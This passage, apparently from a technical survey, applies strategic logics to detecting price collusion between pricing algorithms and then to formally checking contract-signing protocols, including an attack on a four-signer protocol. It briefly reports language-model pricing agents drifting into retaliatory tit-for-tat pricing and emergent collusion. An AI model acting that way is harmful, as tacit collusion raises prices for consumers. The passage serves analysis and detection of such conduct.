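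νX.((HH → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩○"2 high") ∧ (LH → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩○"2 low") ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩○X)

The proposition "2 high" is true in HH and LH, and "2 low" is true in HL and LL. The formula has three parts:

- After both sellers have charged H, seller 2 charges H next. This is the reward.
- After seller 1 has undercut, seller 2 charges L next. This is the punishment.
- The same conditions hold in every possible next state, and therefore forever.

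The empty coalition makes each requirement apply whatever seller 1 does.

When seller 2's strategy is fixed as always high, the first round removes LH because seller 2 doesn't punish seller 1's low price. This leaves {HH, HL, LL}. Seller 1 can reach LH from any of these states by charging L, so each has a possible next state outside the set, and the second round removes all three.

When seller 2 always prices low, HH fails in the first round because it doesn't reward. The other three states remain because they lead only to HL and LL.

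Grim trigger and tit-for-tat both charge H after HH and L after LH. No state fails, so the set never shrinks.

| Seller 2's program | States where the formula is true | At HH |
|---|---|---|
| Always high | none | false |
| Always low | HL, LH, LL | false |
| Grim trigger | all four | true |
| Tit-for-tat | all four | true |

A seller that always charges the low price never rewards anyone, yet the formula is true for it at LL. From LL, the market can only reach HL or LL, so the conditions about HH and LH never apply and the formula is vacuously true. The analyst can avoid this by evaluating the formula at HH, even if the real market is currently at LL.

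Building in both sellers' programs creates a similar problem. If both always charge H, the model's only run from HH never reaches LH. The formula is then true at HH even though neither seller would punish an undercut. Leaving seller 1 free to choose either price includes the undercut in the model, whether or not the real seller 1 would ever make it.

If the analyst builds in neither program, the formula is false in every state, because seller 2 might do anything. Replacing ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ with ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ throughout makes the formula true in every state, because seller 2 can reward and punish. Neither result shows whether seller 2 is colluding.

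A program that chooses its price from the last pair of prices assigns one of two prices to each of four states, so 16 such programs exist. The formula is true at HH for exactly four of them, those that charge H after HH and L after LH. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are two. A third, which Harrington describes as having a one-period punishment, charges H after HH or LL and L otherwise. If both sellers use it, prices go to LL for one period after an undercut and then return to HH. The fourth charges L only after LH.

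For his own version of this market, Harrington considers banning every program whose price depends on the rival's last price, though he says such a rule would not suit real markets. The ban would cover 12 of the 16 programs, including one that charges the opposite of the rival's last price and so responds to undercutting with a high price. The formula is narrower because it requires the reaction to go in a particular direction.

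### Whether the punishment is enough

The formula doesn't include profits, so it can show that seller 2 would retaliate but not that the retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable. Whether undercutting is unprofitable depends on the discount factor δ.

Suppose both sellers use grim trigger and the market is at HH. If seller 1 keeps charging H, its discounted profit is

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ... = 3/(1 − δ).

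If seller 1 undercuts, it earns 5 immediately. Seller 2 then charges L forever, and the best reply is also L, which earns 1 per period from then on. The total is 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Undercutting does not pay if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. The punishment is also credible, because once it has begun, a seller that charges H earns 0 instead of 1 and cannot bring the high prices back. The two grim-trigger programs are therefore in equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2. The formula is true for grim trigger at any δ, including values below 1/2, where undercutting is more profitable.

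Tit-for-tat needs more patient sellers, because seller 1 can undercut and then win back a high price from seller 2 by charging H once. Seller 1 can alternate between L and H and earn 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − δ²). Steady high prices are worth at least as much only if δ is at least 2/3.

Tit-for-tat's threat to punish also may not be credible. Suppose both sellers use it and seller 1 undercuts once. Each then copies the other's last price, so they alternate between HL and LH forever. If seller 2 ignored the undercut and charged H, seller 1 would copy that H and the market would return to HH. When δ is above 2/3, seller 2 earns more by forgiving than by punishing. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies remain best replies after every possible history. Breitmoser states the general result that tit-for-tat is not such an equilibrium.

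This objection is weaker when a seller sets prices with a program it cannot quickly change. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants designed pricing programs and had to leave them unchanged for 50 periods. Since nobody could reconsider a punishment mid-game, the researchers analysed the choice of program as a single decision and used ordinary Nash equilibrium. The sellers could charge any whole-number price from 2 to 10, and the cheaper one made the sale. Every price in that range could be an equilibrium outcome, but any price above 2 required a program that reacted to past prices.

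In the two-price market, two sellers that always charge L are in equilibrium at every δ, so patient sellers could end up at either price, and the equilibrium condition doesn't determine which. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) studies sellers that choose programs instead of prices. Each program sets its price based on the rival's price and responds quickly, while the sellers can change programs only occasionally. With two possible prices and standard profit functions, monopoly pricing is the only equilibrium outcome in this model.

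The two-price market shows one reason why reaction speed matters. If seller 2 could copy seller 1's price within the same period, seller 1 would earn 1 instead of 5 by undercutting. Charging H would then be better even for a seller that cared only about the present.

### Price matching

A shop that promises to match its rival's price, whether the rival raises or lowers it, is using tit-for-tat. A shop that matches price cuts but ignores price rises is using grim trigger. In this market, that shop stays at H after HH, drops to L after LH, and then stays there. The owner may only want to avoid losing customers. The formula is true for both shops because it depends on how the program reacts, not on why anyone chose it.

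Hillenbrand and colleagues modelled their experiment on commercial repricing tools, which change online sellers' prices according to if-then rules and often include ready-made strategies such as price matching. Sellers could hold prices at 10 in equilibrium with a rule that kept the current price after making the last sale and matched the rival's price after losing it. With only two prices, this rule is again grim trigger.

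In one version of the experiment, participants read that both sellers would earn more if both used tit-for-tat with a starting price of 10, and they could select this program with one click. Forty per cent of the programs in this group were tit-for-tat types, compared with 8.1 per cent in the baseline group. The average market price was about 5.3 in this group and 3.4 in the baseline group. A participant in the first group might have clicked the button to coordinate with the other seller, while one in the baseline group might have built the same rule simply to stay competitive. An inspector who saw only the two programs could not tell these motives apart.

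There may be no motive to find. Hartline's survey *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that programs can learn simple cooperative strategies that nobody explicitly programmed. When Hillenbrand and colleagues had language models design the pricing programs and told them only to maximise their own profit, most settled on variants of tit-for-tat with high starting prices.

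The purpose of a matching rule is in dispute in the US Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon. The complaint, as quoted in GeekWire's *FTC vs Amazon filing reveals more claims about Jeff Bezos' alleged role*, says that Amazon never moved first but rapidly copied rivals' prices "to the penny, both up and down", which is essentially tit-for-tat. The Commission alleges that Amazon wanted to discipline rivals that offered discounts. Washington Monthly's *How Amazon's AI Algorithms Raise the Prices You Pay* (2026) explains the allegation that Amazon's subscribers had little reason to shop elsewhere if other retailers could never be cheaper.

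Amazon also uses the term "price matching". It said in a statement that Project Nessie, a separate tool, was meant to stop its price matching from pushing prices down to unsustainable levels.

The district court allowed the claim about price copying to proceed. *The FTC and State Case Against Amazon Highlights Risks and Impacts*, an analysis by the law firm BCLP, reports that the allegations of anticompetitive intent helped persuade the court. It describes the ruling as the first to hold that regularly monitoring and copying rivals' prices can violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, without any claim of collusion. The formula could help show that a program copies prices, but an investigator would have to find evidence of intent elsewhere, such as in company documents.

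Hartline doubts that regulators can reliably tell sellers who price naively from those who manipulate the market, and concludes that ensuring competitive prices would require regulating both. On that view, it matters less that the formula doesn't account for purpose. But a regulator who acted on the formula alone would also catch ordinary price-matching promises.

The formula can still rule out some innocent explanations. Harrington's example is petrol stations that raise prices together because they all pay the same wholesale price. Suppose seller 2's program sets its price from the wholesale cost alone, and the analyst includes this cost in the state. If seller 1 undercuts while the cost stays the same, seller 2 does not react, so the formula is false. An analyst who left the cost out could not represent this program correctly, and might mistake a shared response to costs for a response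 to the rival.

### Different programs, the same prices

Suppose both sellers use the same program and the market starts at HH. Always high, grim trigger and tit-for-tat then all produce the run HH, HH, HH, ... Similarly, always low, grim trigger and tit-for-tat all produce LL, LL, LL, ... if the market starts at LL. An auditor cannot use price records to distinguish the programs within either group, as with the retaliating and rigid pairs that both charged 5. Each seller's regret, which is how much more it would have earned by charging something else against the rival's actual prices, is also the same for every program in a group.

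Someone who sees only the high prices may assume that threats keep them high. In an experiment reported in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, participants built models to explain records of play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When several strategies fitted a record equally well, participants tended to infer one that involved punishment.

The opposite mistake is to treat the absence of punishment as proof that the market is working well. If two sellers always charge H, the formula is false even though their prices are high. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that sellers with separate learning programs and no communication can, with positive probability, reach supracompetitive prices that persist forever, and notes that tests for punishment can miss them. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that prices can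 also become correlated and rise above the competitive level, without any threats, when sellers use simpler software that estimates demand and then chooses the most profitable price.

Low prices do not clear a seller either. At LL, a seller using tit-for-tat charges the same price as one that always charges L, but it would follow its rival upwards. If seller 1 switches to H and stays there, it earns 0 in the first period, seller 2 copies it in the second, and both prices remain high for as long as seller 1 continues. The property "seller 1 can reach a state from which it can keep both prices high forever" is

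μY.(νX.(HH ∧ ⟨⟨1⟩⟩○X) ∨ ⟨⟨1⟩⟩○Y).

At LL, this is true if seller 2 uses tit-for-tat and false if it uses grim trigger or always low.

The experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues supports the idea that the starting price matters as much as the rule. Prices were fairly stable after about the first ten periods. Once the researchers controlled for the lower starting price in each pair, the differences in average price between the experimental groups were no longer statistically significant. Prices were highest when both sellers started high and neither used an aggressive rule.

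Language models may also track each other's prices closely while keeping them low. In Garra's (2026) *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 periods. When one agent's average price was high, the other's usually was too, yet many pairs stayed closer to the competitive price than to the monopoly price. This suggests that the agents responded to each other, but the averages don't show how either would have reacted to a sudden price cut.

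An inspector who can control seller 1's prices can force a deviation and observe seller 2's response:

| Start | Seller 1 charges | Always high | Always low | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | L, H, H | H, H, H | L, L, L | H, L, L | H, L, H |
| LL | H, H, H | H, H, H | L, L, L | L, L, L | L, H, H |

Each of the four programs responds differently to the sequence from HH. One undercut distinguishes always high from the two programs that retaliate. Returning to H then distinguishes tit-for-tat from grim trigger, because only tit-for-tat forgives.

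Starting from LL, seller 1 cannot distinguish grim trigger from always low, whatever prices it charges. Seller 2 keeps charging L, so the market never reaches HH, the only state in which the two programs differ. The inspector has to read the program or run it on an invented price history. Harrington proposes both methods, which he calls static and dynamic testing. For the 16 programs that use only the last pair of prices, it is enough to know what the program charges after HH and after LH to evaluate the formula at HH.

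This test can miss punishment by programs with longer memories. Suppose seller 2 ignores an undercut for one period and then charges L forever. An undercutter earns 5 twice before its profit falls to 1. By a similar calculation to the earlier one, this threat deters undercutting if δ² is at least 1/2, or δ at least about 0.71. But the formula is false for this program because it requires seller 2 to charge L immediately after the undercut. To detect the delayed punishment, the analyst would need states that record more of the price history and a formula that gives seller 2 more time to react.

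## What the logic cannot say, and the extensions that can

AMC can handle delayed punishment, but other questions about sellers require a different logic: whether a single strategy would have two effects at once, whether a pair of strategies is in equilibrium, what sellers can force when each has private information, and whether a price would have been different in another run.

### Holding a strategy fixed

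Each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○ in an AMC formula gives A a new choice of move, so two operators in one formula may rely on two incompatible strategies. Alur and colleagues give an example of a property that rules this out:

∃∃{a}.(∃□p ∧ ∃□q)

Here □ means "always". The formula is true if agent a has a single strategy under which p could stay true forever and q could stay true forever, depending on what the other agents do. It belongs to game logic, which uses separate quantifiers for choosing a strategy (∃∃) and for choosing a run that the strategy allows (∃). According to Alur and colleagues, no AMC formula is equivalent to this one.

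A constructed pricing example shows why. At the start, two sellers simultaneously announce prices that they will keep forever. The states record only seller 2's price, so they are "start", "2 high" and "2 low". Let p be "seller 2 has never charged the low price" and q be "seller 2 has never charged the high price". Both are true at the start.

In one version of this market, seller 2 can announce only "high" or "low". In another, it can also announce "match", which copies seller 1's announcement. With seller 2 as agent a, the game-logic formula is true at the start only if "match" is available, because "high" and "low" each rule out either p or q.

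No AMC formula distinguishes the two versions at the start, so AMC cannot detect the option of matching a rival's price here. The work on effectivity frames showed that the truth of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ depends only on which sets of next states A can force. Without "match", seller 2 can force {2 high} and {2 low}. "Match" adds the set {2 high, 2 low}, but anything true throughout that set is already true throughout {2 high}. The other coalitions can force the same sets in both versions. AMC could distinguish the versions if the states also recorded seller 1's price, because ⟨⟨2⟩⟩○"equal prices" would be true only with "match".

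Game logic is harder to model-check than AMC. Its model-checking problem is complete for doubly exponential time, although it takes polynomial time if the length of the formula is bounded. Game logic also doesn't replace AMC, since each has formulas with no equivalent in the other.

An analyst who already knows the strategy can use something cheaper. Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge (2005), in *A Logic for Strategic Reasoning*, introduce counterfactual ATL, which adds the operator C_i(σ, φ), meaning "if agent i committed to strategy σ, φ would be true". To evaluate it, a checker deletes every transition in which i departs from σ and then evaluates φ in the remaining model. We did the same by hand when we built seller 2's program into the two-price market. With the operator, one formula can compare several programs:

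C₂(tit-for-tat, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩◇HH) ∧ ¬C₂(grim trigger, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩◇HH)

Here ◇ means "eventually". The formula is true at LL because seller 1 can bring back high prices against tit-for-tat but not against grim trigger. Checking takes O(m·ℓ) time, the same as for ATL.

Counterfactual ATL needs a name for every strategy it mentions. Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga's *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies* instead changes the meaning of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, so that the strategy A chooses stays in force for the rest of the formula. For the agent with the single-use voucher, the ordinary ATL formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□⟨⟨a⟩⟩○"spending" is true in "unspent", because an agent that plans to keep the voucher could abandon that plan at any point. With irrevocable strategies the formula is false, since an agent committed to keeping the voucher can never spend it.

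Ågotnes and colleagues prove that ATL cannot express ability in this sense. For strategies without memory, they show that model checking is NP-hard and can be done in polynomial time with access to a solver for NP problems. A note at the start of their paper restricts these complexity results to formulas in which only propositions are negated.

### Named strategies in the mu-calculus

Humml, Schröder and Pattinson (2023), in *The Alternating-Time μ-Calculus With Disjunctive Explicit Strategies*, add named strategies to AMC itself. They replace ⟨⟨C⟩⟩○φ with

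[C, O]φ

where O lists one or more named strategies for some agents outside C. The formula is true if C has a joint move that makes φ true in the next state whatever the others do, provided that the agents covered by O follow a strategy on the list. If O covers nobody, the operator is the ordinary ⟨⟨C⟩⟩○. A named strategy assigns a move to each state and cannot depend on earlier history.

One of their examples is computer memory that corrects errors. It can keep its data intact forever, provided that its environment flips at most one bit per cycle:

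νX.(¬corrupted ∧ [memory, (environment: {no flips, one flip})]X)

The environment may choose a different item from the list in each cycle. Humml and colleagues defend this reading with the example of repeated rock-paper-scissors. If a player had to pick one move for all rounds, an opponent could win every round after the first, which is not what we mean by being able to beat someone at the repeated game.

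C's move must also work against every strategy on the list. Suppose the two-price market is in HL, where grim trigger charges L next and tit-for-tat charges H. Seller 1 can match seller 2's next price if it knows which program it faces, but no single price matches both. So [1, (2: {grim trigger})]"equal prices" and [1, (2: {tit-for-tat})]"equal prices" are both true, but the formula with both programs on the list is false. Strictly, the syntax allows a list of several strategies only if some agent is left over, such as a buyer, but the model-checking results don't depend on this restriction.

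If we name seller 2's strategy s, we can evaluate the reward-and-punishment formula on the open market. We replace each ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩○ with [∅, (2: s)], so we no longer have to delete seller 2's other moves from the model.

This added expressiveness adds little computational complexity. Satisfiability remains EXPTIME-complete, as for AMC. If the model fixes what each name means, model checking is in NP ∩ coNP and takes quasi-polynomial time, which matches the best known bounds for AMC. Humml and colleagues also consider an open interpretation, in which the checker looks for meanings of the names that make the formula true. That problem is in NP, because the checker can guess a move for each name in each state and then check the formula.

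An inspector can use the open interpretation without knowing the sellers' strategies, but it only determines whether *some* strategy fits. On the open two-price market, the reward-and-punishment formula is true at HH because s could mean grim trigger. This shows only that seller 2 is able to reward and punish, which we already knew.

The inspector can get more from the same method by adding observations to the formula and running two checks: whether some strategy consistent with the observations makes the reward-and-punishment formula true, and whether some consistent strategy makes it false. For strategies that depend on the last pair of prices, the answers at HH are:

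| Seller 2's observed behavior | Could the formula be true? | Could it be false? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observed | yes | yes |
| H after HH | yes | yes |
| H after HH, L after LH | yes | no |
| H after LH | no | yes |

However long a record of uninterrupted high prices is, it never goes beyond the second row. One undercut can settle the question if seller 2 follows a fixed rule of this kind.

### Equilibrium

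A formula can express that two strategies are in equilibrium only if it ranges over all of seller 1's alternatives while holding seller 2's strategy fixed, and vice versa.

ATL operators can't hold one agent's strategy fixed while testing whether another could gain by deviating. Suppose that both sellers always charge H. This is not an equilibrium, because seller 1 could earn 5 instead of 3 by undercutting. Yet the formula ¬⟨⟨1⟩⟩○LH, which means that seller 1 cannot force a state in which it alone has charged L, is true, because seller 2 could also charge L. The formula therefore doesn't express the lack of a profitable deviation, since the operator takes account of everything seller 2 might do and not just the strategy seller 2 is using.

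Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, study strategy logic, in which a formula can introduce strategies, assign them to agents and reuse them. The expression (1, x) assigns strategy x to seller 1. If ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the sellers' goals, each a statement about the run, then "a Nash equilibrium exists" is as follows, with ∃ in place of the logic's own symbol:

∃x ∃y (1, x)(2, y) [ (∃z (1, z)ψ₁ → ψ₁) ∧ (∃z (2, z)ψ₂ → ψ₂) ]

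In the first bracket, seller 1 switches to z while seller 2 keeps y. If any such switch would achieve seller 1's goal, x must already achieve it. The second bracket applies the same condition to seller 2. Mogavero and colleagues state that ATL* cannot express this property.

The goals in this formula are either achieved or not, but sellers also care how much they earn. Suppose each seller's goal is to earn at least 3 in every period. Starting from HH, two sellers that always charge H both achieve this goal, so they satisfy the equilibrium condition even though either could earn more by undercutting the other. Expressing the earlier comparison of discounted profits requires a logic with numerical rewards.

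Model checking for strategy logic is also very slow in the worst case. The time needed is polynomial in the size of the model but nonelementary in the length of the formula, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) bounds it. The difficulty grows with how often a formula alternates between "there is a strategy" and "for all strategies". The Nash formula alternates only once, so it is far from the worst case. Mogavero and colleagues also identify a fragment that is no harder to check than ATL*, but its formulas can concern only one goal at a time, whereas the Nash formula compares several.

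A second paper titled *Reasoning about Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2016) reports that satisfiability is undecidable for strategy logic, so no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether a specification is consistent. Satisfiability is decidable in doubly exponential time for the one-goal fragment.

Much of this computational complexity comes from quantifying over unknown strategies. If the analyst has two particular strategies to check, counterfactual ATL can express that they are in equilibrium in a one-period game. Van der Hoek and colleagues encode payoffs as propositions such as "seller 1 earns at least 3". A strategy is a best response to the rival's if it achieves every payoff level that the seller could achieve while the rival keeps to its strategy. Checking this takes time proportional to the size of the model and the length of the formula, though the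 formula needs a clause for each payoff level.

#### Can AMC express equilibrium?

AMC can express more than ATL*, so a limit on ATL* does not automatically apply to it. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2018) supplies an argument that extends the limit to AMC. Two game structures are bisimilar if we can pair up their states so that paired states have the same propositions, and the same joint move leads from paired states to paired states. Every coalition can then force corresponding results in both structures, so each round of a fixed-point calculation gives corresponding sets of states, and no AMC formula can distinguish the two structures.

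Gutierrez and colleagues found two bisimilar games, one with a Nash equilibrium and one without. In their example, player 1 wants p to be true at some point, player 2 wants the same for q, and player 3 wants to prevent both. Merging two identical parts of the game removes the equilibrium, so no AMC formula can express that a Nash equilibrium exists across all game structures.

Merging bisimilar states matters because a strategy can depend on which states the players have visited. Suppose three sellers compete and the propositions record only the lowest price. The states "seller 1 undercut" and "seller 2 undercut" may then be bisimilar. Merging them prevents seller 3 from responding differently depending on who undercut, so a threat that supported an equilibrium may disappear. Model checkers routinely merge such states to save time, which is safe for checking AMC formulas but not for analyzing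 equilibria.

The problem does not arise in every market. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that bisimilar games have matching equilibria when there are two players whose goals depend only on the propositions along the run. The same is true for any number of players if each state records exactly what everyone last chose. The two-price market meets both conditions when the sellers have goals of this kind, so the bisimulation argument doesn't show that AMC can't express equilibrium there, although this doesn't give us a formula for it. *Expressiveness and Complexity Results for Strategic Reasoning* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge, 2015) shows that a logic weaker than ATL* can specify equilibria in sequential games, where players take turns.

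Another approach is to make equilibrium a basic operator. *Reasoning about Equilibria in Game-like Concurrent Systems* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge) defines [NE]φ, which is true if φ holds on every run that a Nash equilibrium can produce. An analyst could use it to ask whether rational sellers must end up at high prices. For patient sellers in the two-price market the answer would be no, since always charging L is an equilibrium too.

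Strategy logic does not make AMC redundant. Hausmann and colleagues describe AMC as contained in strategy logic, while Humml and colleagues presume that it is not, because strategy logic has no fixed points. Humml and colleagues are right about the version that Mogavero and colleagues defined in 2011. In a structure where no agent ever has more than one move, each state has only one run, and there are no strategies to choose between. Strategy logic then reduces to linear temporal logic, the language it uses to describe runs, which cannot express "p is true at every second step", although AMC can. Mogavero and colleagues mention that one could build strategy logic on the linear mu-calculus instead, which would remove this obstacle.

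### Private information

AMC and ATL assume that every agent sees the complete state. A seller usually cannot see its rival's costs or the internal memory of its rival's software.

Suppose seller 2's program has a hidden mode, and will charge H next if the mode is "friendly" and L if it is "hostile". Seller 1 wants to match that price. Under the usual definition, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩○"equal prices" is true in both modes, because each mode has a price that works. But seller 1 doesn't know which price that is. For "can force" to mean something seller 1 could reliably do, its strategy has to choose the same move in all situations it can't tell apart.

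Adding a knowledge operator to AMC is not enough. In epistemic logic, K₁φ means that φ is true in every state that seller 1 cannot distinguish from the real one. K₁⟨⟨1⟩⟩○"equal prices" is still true, because in each mode some price works. Seller 1 knows that a suitable price exists but does not know which price it is. To capture this distinction, an epistemic version of AMC also needs a stricter coalition operator, which requires a single move to succeed from every state the agent cannot rule out.

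Repeating the stricter operator inside a fixed point still doesn't capture everything an agent with memory can do. Suppose seller 1 can see the mode today but not tomorrow, and has to match seller 2's price the day after. A seller that remembers today's mode can do this, but the fixed-point calculation misses it because it works backwards from the goal. Tomorrow's two states look the same to the seller and no single price works in both, so neither enters the set, and therefore today's states don't either. Memory made no difference to such goals when agents saw the complete state, but here the calculation finds only what an agent can achieve using its current view alone.

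Ågotnes and colleagues combine knowledge with irrevocable strategies to describe an agent that must act on what it sees. Their formula requires that, at each step until the goal, the agent know which move its chosen strategy will make. It could not know this if the strategy called for different moves in two states it cannot tell apart. They also report that deciding whether a single agent without memory can reach a goal under this restriction is NP-complete.

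Memory makes the problem much harder. Alur and colleagues study ATL for players who each observe only some of the propositions, and whose strategies may depend on everything they have observed so far. The members of a coalition must be able to observe the propositions in their goal, because otherwise they could not tell whether they had achieved it. Model checking is still undecidable for cooperating players, even if the players take turns and the formula is simply ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇p. Alur and colleagues credit this result to Mihalis Yannakakis.

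A computer could still search through longer and longer plans for the coalition. The search will eventually find a successful plan if the coalition can force p, but otherwise it never ends, and no algorithm can determine for every model when to give up. An analyst may still find the answer for some models. Two sellers who see each other's posted prices but not each other's costs form a coalition of this type.

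When players take turns, the problem is EXPTIME-complete for formulas whose coalitions each contain only one player. The checker constructs the game as that player sees it, which can be exponentially larger than the original. In a market where sellers take turns, an inspector who knows seller 2's program can add it to the model, leaving only seller 1 with choices. This avoids undecidability even if seller 1 cannot see the program's internal memory.

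### Comparing runs

A regulator might want to know whether seller 2's price would have been the same without data about seller 1. Answering this requires comparing two runs in which seller 2 has the same program and costs but seller 1 behaves differently. Seller 2 passes if it charges the same price in both runs every day. A single run isn't enough, because seller 2 might have charged H in response to seller 1 or might have charged it anyway.

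Hyperproperties are properties that relate several runs. Strategy logic can express limited comparisons of this kind. The Nash formula compares the run without a deviation to the run with one, but only by whether each achieves a goal. HyperATL*, an extension of ATL*, gives runs names so that a formula can compare their prices day by day.

If seller 2's program is known, the analyst can stay within AMC by changing the model instead of the logic. The new model contains two copies of the market that run in parallel, with the same program for seller 2 in each. Seller 1 is free to act differently in the two copies. Let "same" be true when seller 2's latest prices in the two copies agree. The requirement is then

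νX.(same ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩○X).

Suppose both copies of the two-price market start at HH. If seller 2 always charges H, the formula is true. If seller 2 uses tit-for-tat, seller 1 can undercut in one copy and charge H in the other. Seller 2's prices in the two copies then differ one period later, so the formula is false.

Of the 16 programs that use only the last pair of prices, seven satisfy the formula from this starting point. Four are the programs that Harrington's proposed ban would leave legal. In the other three, the price depends on the rival's last price, but only in situations that cannot arise from HH. For instance, one charges H after HH or LH, and would react to seller 1's price only after charging L itself, which it never does. The two-run test therefore detects the rival's influence only when it changes the program's actual behavior, while the ban covers any dependence on the rival's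 price in the program's rule. Neither distinguishes punishments from other reactions.

In a market with changing costs, the analyst should compare only runs in which costs agree:

νX.(same ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩○("same costs" → X))

A petrol station that sets its price from the wholesale cost alone would pass this test, whatever its competitors charged.

Using two copies of the market squares the number of states, and comparing three runs would cube it. The method also relies on knowing the program. If the model left seller 2 free to choose, seller 2 could behave differently in each copy, and AMC cannot express the requirement that it use the same strategy in both.

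## Contract signing and household energy: checks on published rules

Designers of contract-signing protocols and energy-sharing schemes often publish their rules in full, so an analyst can model the rules before anyone uses the system. Researchers have checked both kinds of system for ways some participants could work together at the expense of others. Such a check can reveal an opportunity to do this, but it cannot show that anyone has taken it.

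### Signing a contract over a network

When people sign a contract over a network, somebody has to send a signature first, and the recipient can keep it and send nothing back. As Chadha, Kremer and Scedrov (2005) explain in *Formal analysis of multi-party contract signing*, the signers can avoid this by sending their signatures to a trusted party, T, which distributes them once it has them all. But T then becomes a bottleneck because it has to handle every contract. In an optimistic protocol, the signers deal with each other directly and contact T only if something goes wrong. T replies with either an abort token or a signed contract.

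A good protocol gives each honest signer three guarantees, even if all the other signers are dishonest and work together:

- Fairness: if anyone else gets the honest signer's signature, the honest signer can get everyone else's.
- Timeliness: the honest signer can always finish instead of waiting forever.
- Abuse-freeness: the others can never prove to an outsider that they have the power to choose between completing the contract and aborting it.

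To illustrate abuse, Chadha and colleagues imagine that Alice wants to sell a house to Charlie. She starts a contract with Bob just to make Charlie raise his offer. This works if she can prove to Charlie that she can decide whether the sale to Bob goes through.

Suppose that signer 1 is honest. Let "released" mean that at least one other signer has signer 1's signature, and "obtained" mean that signer 1 has all the others' signatures. Fairness for signer 1 in ATL is

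⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□(released → ⟨⟨1⟩⟩◇obtained)

and the equivalent AMC formula is

νX.((released → μY.(obtained ∨ ⟨⟨1⟩⟩○Y)) ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩○X).

The formula includes the dishonest signers only implicitly, as the "others" in ⟨⟨1⟩⟩○, so signer 1 needs moves that work whatever they do together. In a naive protocol, signer 1 sends its signature to signer 2, who is then supposed to send its own back. The formula is false for this protocol because signer 2 can quit after receiving the signature, leaving signer 1 no way to obtain signer 2's.

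Chadha and colleagues also use a simpler condition, which requires "obtained" to be true whenever signer 1 has stopped and "released" is true. This condition is too weak on its own, because the naive protocol satisfies it if signer 1 never stops before receiving a signature. A cheated signer 1 then waits forever. But Chadha and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent in any protocol that satisfies timeliness. If someone has signer 1's signature and signer 1 can always reach a point where it stops, the simpler condition guarantees that signer 1 has the other signatures when it stops.

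The simpler condition makes errors easier to diagnose, because if it fails, a model checker can print a run that leads to the failure. A single run generally can't show why signer 1 has no successful strategy, since that depends on every strategy it might choose.

### Two signers

In *Game Analysis of Abuse-Free Contract Signing*, Kremer and Raskin (2002) used ATL to check two contract-signing protocols, each with two signers. They modelled each protocol as an alternating transition system, an earlier kind of game structure. Each agent's move is a set of possible next states, and the sets chosen by all the agents have exactly one state in common, which becomes the next state.

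They concentrated on abuse-freeness and found its definition ambiguous, so they proposed a stronger one. As Chadha and colleagues describe the new definition, dishonest signers must be unable to prevent a successful outcome once they can prove that the honest signer has started the protocol.

Proof matters because protocol designers cannot always remove a signer's power to decide the outcome. An optimistic signer prefers to wait a while before contacting T. Chadha and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that in any two-party protocol with such a signer, the other signer can decide the outcome at some point. A designer can still try to stop the other signer from proving that power to anyone.

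### An attack on a four-signer protocol

Chadha and colleagues then studied protocols for more than two signers, including one that Juan Garay and Philip MacKenzie published in 1999. They used Mocha, a model checker for ATL, and wrote a program to generate the model for a given number of signers. With four signers, the main protocol has 41 messages, and signers can make 36 different requests to T for a signed contract.

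The model contains an honest and a dishonest version of each signer. An honest signer sends a message only when the protocol calls for it. A dishonest signer can send any message once it has the information to compose it, and can quit at any time or continue when it should have stopped. T is always honest. The model covers a single contract with private communication and leaves out cryptographic details.

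In the Garay–MacKenzie protocol, signers exchange increasing levels of promises to sign before they exchange signatures. T can convert a promise into a signature. A signer who has contacted T must stop taking part in the main protocol.

T sometimes has to overturn an earlier abort. A dishonest signer could get an abort token from T, continue the protocol, and collect an honest signer's signature without sending one back. If T upheld the abort, the honest signer would get nothing. T therefore keeps a list of the signers who have received an abort, and a second list, F, that helps it decide when to overturn an abort. Chadha and colleagues note that Garay and MacKenzie never clearly explained what F means.

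In one attack, signers 1, 3 and 4 cheat signer 2:

1. Signer 3 asks T to abort at the start, receives an abort token and carries on with the protocol.
2. When signer 1 has a second-level promise from signer 2, it asks T for a signed contract. T refuses and puts signer 2 on list F. Signer 1 carries on too.
3. Signers 3 and 4 withhold their fourth-level promises, so signer 2 has to ask T for a signed contract. T refuses because signer 2 is on F.
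4. Signer 4 asks T for a signed contract. T overturns the abort and sends signer 4 the contract, including signer 2's signature.

Signer 2 has no contract, and T ignores any further request from it.

Chadha and colleagues found one such attack by hand, after noticing an error in Garay and MacKenzie's proof that the protocol was correct. Mocha found seven more. At least one of the eight attacks works against each of signers 1, 2 and 3, but none works against signer 4.

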